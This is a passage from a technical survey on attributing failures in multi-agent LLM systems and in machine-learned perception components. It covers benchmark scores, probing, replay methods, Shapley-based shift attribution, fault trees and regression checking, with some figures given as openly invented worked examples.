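The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model also knew the right answer to the task.

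| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Binary search | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log helps identify the agent that caused the failure, but the step where it happened is easier to find by reading the log in pieces. All three methods did worse than chance at finding the step in the logs of assembled teams when they weren't given the right answer to the task.

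The two averages in the paper's summary, 53.5 per cent accuracy for agents and 14.2 per cent for steps, come from different methods, though the summary attributes both to "the best method". The all-at-once method averages 53.5 per cent for agents but only about 9 per cent for steps, while the step-by-step method averages about 32 per cent for agents and 14.2 per cent for steps. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two, finding the agent first and then searching only that agent's steps. On the Magentic-One logs, the combination raised step accuracy to 12.3 per cent but used nearly nine times as much text as the all-at-once method.

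These scores are from 2025, and newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on part of Who&When.

| Model | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
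| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 logs. The smaller set is Magentic-One, where a single log changes a model's score by 3.6 points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The improvement since GPT-4o in finding the step that caused the failure is too large to be explained by the small test sets. However, the benchmark has been public since 2025, and some models may have seen its labels in training.

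### Does the model know more than it answers?

Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know why small language models do so badly at this task. They studied seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. For each model, they trained a linear probe to recognise the failing step from the model's activations at the end of each step, then chose the step that the probe scored highest.

They also tried to make the models use this information, using a method they call grafting. They looked for attention heads that focus on the failing step just before the model answers, and for other heads that strongly influence which step number the model writes. On a new log, the program takes a vote among the first group to choose a step, then changes the second group's output to make that step's number more likely. The table shows the range of step accuracy across the seven models, in per cent.

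| Logs | Best of three prompts | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled teams | 11–24 | 37–48 | 22–38 |
| Magentic-One | 4–18 | 18–29 | 11–29 |

For every model, grafting found the step that caused the failure more often than the best prompt did. It was less reliable for agents, where it did worse than the best prompt in 3 of 14 cases.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models already encode which step failed but do not output it. The comparison does not quite establish this, because the probe and the search for useful attention heads both used logs with labelled failing steps, while the prompted models received no such training. A probe could do well by learning that failures in this benchmark tend to come from certain agents or certain parts of the log. Training a simple classifier on only each step's position and the agent's name would show how much of the probe's accuracy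 comes from these patterns.

The researchers also suggest that larger models do not solve the problem, and describe the commercial models as only modestly better on the Magentic-One logs. Their step-level results contradict this. The commercial models scored 25 to 39 per cent on those logs, compared with 0 to 11 per cent for the seven small models with the same kind of prompt.

### Logs that include what each agent saw

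Some failures are impossible to attribute from the log, however good the judge is. The Who&When logs record what the agents wrote but not everything they received. If a search agent looks up the wrong museum, it may have misread a clear instruction or followed a bad one, and the log may not show which. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21 per cent of the Who&When logs lack the information needed to attribute the failure reliably.

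The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems, including one that repairs software. Each record contains the full input and output of every step, the use of tools and the design of the system. It also comes with a working copy, so researchers can rerun the system.

The best method without replay was a judge that could move around the record and look up individual steps. Using GPT-4o, it identified the right agent in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent. When the researchers hid the agents' inputs and the information about the system's design, these figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Hiding only the inputs reduced step accuracy to 19 per cent, so the missing inputs accounted for most of the drop in step accuracy.

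Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In the Magentic-One runs, the judge found the failing step in 52 per cent of cases when it was in the last third of the run, but in only 8 per cent when it was in the first third. A bad plan may not cause visible problems until much later, after other agents have acted on it.

### Running the step again

A judge that reads a log can only guess what would have happened if something in the run had been different. *DoVer* (2025) treats such a guess as a hypothesis and tests it by intervening in the run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) also argues for running the alternative instead of guessing its outcome.

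In Chen and colleagues' replay method, the judge proposes up to three failing steps and describes what each should have produced. The program then reruns the task up to a proposed step, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and checks whether the next three steps go as expected. Step accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, or about seven more of the 220 runs, while agent accuracy hardly changed.

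This gain is small partly because the test is limited. It stops after three steps because the researchers found that many runs fail later for other reasons. It can show that a step's immediate consequences improve, but not that the whole task would have succeeded. The same model also proposes the failing step and decides what the correct result should look like, so a misunderstanding can affect both.

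*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead has the same agent repeat a step and measures how the distribution of final outcomes changes. This takes many runs because agents behave partly at random. The method can also use Shapley values to divide responsibility among interacting steps. The evidence for the method comes from artificial cases with known answers.

Repeating a step is a different test from correcting it. If the search agent misreads the museum's web page every time, repeating step 2 changes nothing, so the step doesn't appear to have caused the failure. Correcting the date would reveal the mistake. Repetition is better for showing whether an agent makes a mistake occasionally or regularly.

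Replays can also help decide between the two definitions of the failing step. Suppose the search agent misreports a date 30 per cent of the time and no other agent introduces an error. The table shows the chance that the museum task fails with a checking agent that catches 90 per cent of wrong dates and with one that catches 10 per cent.

| Point in the run | Good checking agent | Poor checking agent |
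|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 3% | 27% |
| After the search agent reports the wrong date | 10% | 90% |
| After the checking agent approves it | 100% | 100% |

With the good checking agent, most of the risk of failure appears at step 4, when the agent makes a rare mistake, whereas with the poor one the run is almost certain to fail from step 2. The log is the same in both cases, so no judge could tell them apart by reading it. An engineer could estimate the chance of failure at each step by restarting the system from that step many times.

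### Is there one responsible step?

Most benchmarks accept only one answer for each log. The all-at-once method's prompt, reproduced in *ASCon* (2026), even requires the model to pick the most likely culprit if no agent made an obvious mistake. Expecting a single answer is the wrong way to frame the problem, as In, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. A task often has several good solutions, and people judge a step by the solution they have in mind. If an agent starts by writing code, someone who expected a web search may call that the mistake, while someone else may see nothing wrong until the code fails.

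For the benchmark MP-Bench, three experts independently examined 289 failed runs. They could mark as many steps as they liked, and explained what the agent should have done instead. The experts differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. The benchmark keeps these differences and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them.

Other benchmarks report more agreement, but their figures measure different things. Chen and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

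α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if random labels would differ 80 per cent of the time and the annotators' labels differ 29 per cent of the time, alpha is about 0.64. The paper reports an alpha of 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents. It also says that the three annotators divided the runs evenly among themselves, so it is unclear how many runs more than one person labelled before the discussions began.

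In Who&When, the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels, and discussed these until everyone agreed. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. The agreement partly reflects the discussion, and other experts might have settled on different steps.

Replays can resolve the factual parts of this disagreement, such as whether the run would have succeeded with a different search, but they cannot settle whether to blame the agent that made a mistake or the one that should have caught it. Both answers are useful if a team can improve either agent.

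In and colleagues go further and attribute language models' poor scores mainly to benchmarks that accept only one answer. They report that models sampled several times find many of the steps that experts marked. As with the alternative repairs for training programs, accepting several answers is fairer but also rewards lucky guesses. The one-answer rule cannot fully explain the low scores, because newer models score considerably higher on the same labels.

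Totals over many failures may be more useful than any single log for deciding which component to work on. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each Magentic-One agent was responsible for a failure. All three judging methods attributed more decisive errors to the web-browsing agent than to any other agent, as the experts did, even though the methods rarely identified the right step. But this result covers only one system, and a judge that defaulted to the browsing agent in unclear cases would have reached the same conclusion.

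## How much of the failure rate does a located fault explain?

Counting how often each component is at fault helps a team choose where to work. Before making a repair, the team also wants to know how many failures it would prevent and how much harm those failures do. Nobody has observed the system without the fault, so any estimate of this depends on an assumption about what the repair would change.

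### Failures attributable to a slice

The simplest estimate compares a slice with a reference group:

attributable failures = inputs in the slice × (failure rate in the slice − failure rate in the reference group)

In the invented test set, the miss rate is 11 per cent for the 3,200 small pedestrians and 1 per cent for the large ones. Lowering the small pedestrians' rate to 1 per cent would remove 3,200 × 10% = 320 of the 420 misses, or 76 per cent, give or take about 36 misses of sampling error. The estimate depends on the reference group, so comparing small pedestrians with the overall rate of 4.2 per cent gives only 218 misses, because the overall rate already includes the missed small pedestrians.

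The same formula gives 2,000 × (9% − 3%) = 120 misses for night. A repair would prevent all 320 misses among small pedestrians only if it made them as easy to detect as large ones. Attributing the 120 misses to darkness assumes that night pedestrians differ from day pedestrians only in the light, but the comparison within size groups showed that size accounts for the entire gap. Better lighting alone would therefore prevent none of these misses. They would disappear if pedestrians appeared large as often at night as they do by day.

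The two estimates add up to 440, more than the total number of misses, because they count many of the same images. Attributable failures for overlapping slices therefore can't be treated as separate shares of the total.

Even a sound estimate of how many failures a fault explains is only an upper limit on how many a fix will prevent. In the invented training experiment, correcting the loss function lowered the miss rate on small pedestrians from 11 to 4.8 per cent, which prevents about 198 misses rather than the estimated 320. The rest may come from something retraining cannot change, such as how few pixels a distant person covers.

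### From the test set to the road

Teams often put extra difficult cases into a test set, so its failure rate may differ from the rate in use. If the team knows how common each slice is in use, it can reweight the results:

expected miss rate = sum over slices of (share in use × miss rate in the slice)

The overall miss rate on the test set is 0.32 × 11% + 0.68 × 1% = 4.2%. If small pedestrians make up only 10% of real encounters, the rate on the road would be 0.10 × 11% + 0.90 × 1% = 2%. The fault would then account for 1 of those 2 percentage points, or half of the misses, compared with three quarters in the test set.

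An equivalent method is to weight the test images. Each small pedestrian counts as 0.10/0.32 = 0.31 of an image, and each large one as 0.90/0.68 = 1.32. Both methods assume that the miss rate within each slice is the same on the road as in the test. If small pedestrians on real roads are more often half hidden, the true rate will be above 2 per cent, and detecting this would require labelled images from the road.

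In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) build this separation into a safety argument for the perception components of self-driving cars. They state separate limits for how often a component errs under a given condition and how often that condition occurs. When the car moves to a foggier city, a team can update the frequency of fog without remeasuring everything else.

### When a rare slice carries most of the risk

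Misses also differ in the harm they do. Salay and colleagues point out that failing to detect a nearby vehicle can be hazardous, while missing a distant one may be harmless. To account for this, the team multiplies each slice's misses by the expected harm per miss. The table shows this calculation for 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, using invented chances of injury.

| Pedestrian | Encounters | Miss rate | Misses | Chance that a miss causes injury | Expected injuries |
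|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 | 11% | 1,100 | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Large, in view for some time | 89,500 | 0.95% | 850 | 0.2% | 1.7 |
| Large, steps out just ahead of the car | 500 | 10% | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | | 12.8 |

People who step out just ahead of the car account for 2.5 per cent of the misses but 78 per cent of the expected injuries. A team that ranked slices by attributable failures would work on small pedestrians first and leave the cause of most expected injuries for later.

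The test set measures the most important figure here least precisely. If such people were equally common among its large pedestrians, the test set would contain about 38 of them, with 4 misses. The plausible miss rate would then range from about 4 to 24 per cent, and the expected injuries in that row from about 4 to 24. More test images of this situation would reduce the uncertainty far more than thousands of ordinary street scenes.

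### Dividing a drop in performance among several changes

When a model does worse in a new place than in the old one, several things have usually changed at once, and their effects may not simply add up. Suppose a detector has moved to a foggier city (change A), in a car with a different camera (change B).

| Conditions | Error |
|---|---|
| Old weather, old camera | 4% |
| New weather, old camera | 6% |
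| Old weather, new camera | 5% |
| New weather, new camera | 10% |

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the Shapley value to divide up such a drop, as DivExplorer does with the divergence of a slice. A adds 2 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes after B, so its share is the average, 3.5. B adds 1 point if it comes first and 4 if it comes after A, so its share is 2.5. The two shares add up to the full rise of 6 points.

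These shares do not predict how much a repair would reduce the error. Going back to the old weather would lower the error from 10 to 5 per cent, a drop of 5 points, although the weather's share is only 3.5. Going back to the old camera would lower it by 4 points, although the camera's share is 2.5. The repairs reduce the error by more than the shares because the two changes together add much more error than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits that extra error equally between them. An engineer who can undo only one change will learn more from the rows of the table than from the shares.

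In practice nobody has data for the two middle rows, since the old weather never occurred with the new camera. Zhang and colleagues estimate them by reweighting the old data, much as the pedestrian team did. They train one classifier to tell new data from old using a variable together with its causes, and another using the causes alone. The weight is the ratio of their odds:

weight = odds(new | variable and its causes) / odds(new | causes alone)

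If the old and new datasets are the same size and nothing in the data causes the weather, the second odds are 1. If the first classifier assigns a foggy scene a 0.8 probability of being new, the first odds are 4, so the scene counts four times. If the old data contain no fog, weighting cannot correct for its absence.

### Why the attribution needs a causal graph

The method requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The graph breaks the data into separate mechanisms:

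P(all variables) = product over variables of P(variable | its direct causes)

Any of the mechanisms could be responsible for a failure, and Zhang and colleagues show why the data alone are not enough to determine which one is. Suppose a model predicts Y from X, and both are higher on average in the new setting. Either X causes Y and the change began in X, or Y causes X and the change began in Y. In their example, the error rises by the same amount in both cases, but the mechanism responsible is different. They also assume that every variable in the graph is recorded and that the mechanisms change independently of one another. The method needs labelled data from both settings too, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes.

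A causal graph can include the software that prepares the data. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) treats a failed job that fills a column with blanks as a changed mechanism, alongside changes in the population. The distinction matters because a team should rerun a failed job but may have to retrain the model after a population change. Some methods need no causal graph, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* points out that they don't explicitly separate the two causes.

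Even a correct attribution may not identify what needs repair. Suppose the time of day affects how large pedestrians appear, and size alone affects the miss rate. If night driving rises from 20 to 50 per cent of encounters, the invented detector's miss rate rises from 4.2 to 6 per cent. The method would assign all 1.8 points to the time of day, because nothing else changed. That correctly identifies what changed, but fitting brighter headlights would not lower the miss rate, because they would not make pedestrians appear larger.

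### How well the attribution works

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on changes they had made themselves. In one experiment they generated artificial faces, altered between one and six of nine mechanisms, such as how often men wear lipstick, and checked whether the largest attributions went to the altered ones. The average score was 1.00 with one altered mechanism and between 0.72 and 0.93 with more than one. High scores are weaker evidence when many mechanisms were altered, because the method was told how many to name. When six were altered, picking six of the nine at random would find two thirds of them on average.

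A test with coloured digits shows that the attribution depends on the model as well as the data. When the link between colour and label changed, a model that relied on colour lost accuracy, and the method attributed the drop to that link. For a second model, trained to ignore colour, the method attributed almost nothing to the same change.

The most practical experiment tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The researchers trained it on patients from the Midwestern United States, leaving out many older patients to widen the gap between the regions, and applied it to patients from the South. The method assigned 29.5 per cent of the rise in error to the difference in age. The researchers then added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, which improved its performance in the South by 10.8 per cent and narrowed the gap by 36.6 per cent. This also worked better than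 retraining on data from both regions.

The retraining supports the attribution, though the researchers were partly restoring patients they had removed. The two percentages also measure different things, because the attribution changes the data while holding the model fixed, and the repair changes the model. A gap between two regions can narrow because a model gets worse in its home region, so the improvement in the South is better evidence than a narrower gap.

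The 29.5 per cent is uncertain too, because the method had data on only 250 Southern patients. In a simulation with a known answer, even with 5,000 samples, the typical error of one attribution was about as large as the attribution itself. With 50,000 samples, it fell to about a quarter of the attribution. The graph can also be wrong. When the researchers reversed the graph's arrow in that simulation, the method identified two mechanisms as causes although only one had changed.

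On tumour images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the loss in accuracy to differences in the images rather than in how images relate to diagnoses. The true split is unknown, so this result can't be checked against it. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a more detailed graph for programs that outline structures in medical scans, so that it can separate the effect of a new scanner from that of a new way of drawing the outlines.

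### When Shapley values blame the wrong variable

Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis*, found conditions under which Shapley values misattribute single, unusually large prediction errors. In simulated data, they added a disturbance to one variable and checked whether that variable received the largest attribution. The method failed when the disturbance was no larger than the average of the ordinary noise. With average noise of 0.5, it found the right variable at disturbances of 0.6 and 0.7 but not at 0.5. It also had trouble when the disturbed variable had almost no effect on the outcome.

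The trouble with ineffective variables is only partly a flaw in the method, since a variable with no influence on an outcome cannot have caused it. The failure with small disturbances is more worrying, because the method could miss a modest defect in a noisy sensor. Neither result carries over directly to a comparison of two datasets, where a small change repeated over thousands of inputs can be easy to detect. A team can test its own case by planting a change of realistic size and checking whether the method finds it.

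### Fault trees with a learned component

Safety engineers also have to work out how a component's errors contribute to accidents. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and branches into the events that could cause it. An event's probability is roughly the sum of its causes' probabilities if any one of several rare causes is enough, and their product if several independent causes must occur together.

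*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies this to an aircraft emergency-braking system. The system uses a camera and a neural network to detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and it warns the crew. Pai considers only the warning. Because it backs up pilots who are already looking for signs, the safety assessment rates its malfunction as minor. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure once per 1,000 flight hours, with stricter limits for more severe failures. Based on this limit, the assessment allows the detection component 2 unreported signs per 10,000 taxi operations.

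Fault trees in aviation normally leave out software errors. Pai includes the network because troublesome inputs turn up with some frequency, which gives its systematic errors a probability. The component examines 12 images of each sign and reports the sign if the network finds it in at least 6, so it takes 7 misses to fail. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, then:

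P(sign not reported) = sum from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images the network misses. The result stays within the allowance of one failure in 5,000 as long as p is below about 12.4 per cent. Pai sets the requirement at 10 per cent, so a network that misses one image in ten can apparently stay within the allowance.

### Why successive frames are not independent

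That calculation is wrong if the misses cluster. Successive images show the same sign in the same light through the same lens, so a network that misses the sign in one image will often miss it in the next. In each row below, the network misses the sign in 10 per cent of images. The last column compares the result with the allowance of 0.02 per cent.

| How the misses are distributed | Signs not reported | Compared with the allowance |
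|---|---|---|
| Independently from image to image | 0.005% | A quarter |
| 1% of signs are hard, and the network misses 80% of their images | 0.98% | 49 times |
| The network misses 10% of signs in every image | 10% | 500 times |

In the middle row, a slice containing 1% of the signs causes nearly all the failures, but readers can't tell this from the average miss rate.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements because random behaviour lies between always right and always wrong. He adds that engineers must test the finished component on realistic sequences. The table shows that the argument about random behaviour is not enough, since a network can meet the 10 per cent limit per image and still far exceed the allowance. The safety argument therefore has to depend on the requirement for whole sequences.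 Showing with 95 per cent confidence that this requirement holds would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure.

The same problem arises in automated driving, where a crash can depend on how many errors occur in a row. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after 9 consecutive missed detections, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. If a detector missed 10 per cent of frames independently, the chance of missing 14 given frames in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. With the same overall miss rate, but a 90 per cent chance that each miss is followed by another, it would be about 2.5 per cent. Salay and colleagues therefore define hazards as patterns of errors over a stretch of driving, such as the sequence of misses that would make a car turn left in front of oncoming traffic.

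### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent such shared causes. Like Zhang's causal graph, it consists of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. A variable for "hard to see" could influence all 12 images of a sign, which would reproduce the middle row of the table. The network can also update its probabilities while the system runs.

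*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian network for simulated vehicles that follow each other closely and read speed-limit signs. A monitor, SafeML, compares each image with training images of the sign that the classifier predicted, and raises a flag if the colours differ too much. The network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors.

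In one case the classifier misread a sign, but speed and distance looked acceptable. Without the monitor, the most probable state was "fully safe", at 42 per cent. When the monitor raised its flag, the most probable state became a critical classifier failure, at 54 per cent, which triggers a fallback to a simpler driving mode.

The demonstration covers only a few images, and the monitor also flagged two that the classifier had read correctly. The 54 per cent comes from probability tables the researchers supplied, and they did not compare it with how often the classifier was wrong after a flag. The example shows how an alarm can be used in a safety calculation, but a real safety case would need measured rates of missed and false alarms under each driving condition.

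### Checking a repair for new failures

A repair can also add failures, as Arachne's did. A team should therefore run the old and new versions on the same images and count the changes in both directions, slice by slice. Suppose the corrected loss function has these effects on the invented test set:

| Pedestrian | Newly detected | Newly missed | Net change in misses | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
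|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 210 | 12 | −198 | 11% | 4.8% |
| Large | 20 | 54 | +34 | 1% | 1.5% |

The repair reduces total misses from 420 to 256, but it increases misses of large pedestrians, who are much more common on the road. Among 100,000 real encounters, it would prevent 620 misses of small pedestrians and cause 450 of large ones, a net reduction of only 170.

A new version can have fewer misses than the old one and still cause more injuries. With the invented chances of injury used earlier, preventing 620 misses avoids 0.62 injuries. The 450 new misses cause at least 0.9, even if none of them involves a person who steps out just ahead of the car. On these numbers, the team should not release the new version, although it removes 39 per cent of the misses in the test.

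The check is weakest for rare slices. If the miss rate among people who step out rose from 10 to 15 per cent, there would be only about two more misses in the 38 test images, which could easily happen by chance. Detecting such a rise reliably would take roughly 700 images for each version. The team should therefore decide before the repair which slices must not get worse, and collect enough examples of them, including new ones that it has not used to choose between repairs.

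The team should repeat the comparison over several retrained versions. It should then test the exact version that will go into the car together with the tracker and braking controller, because the team may have tuned those to the old detector.
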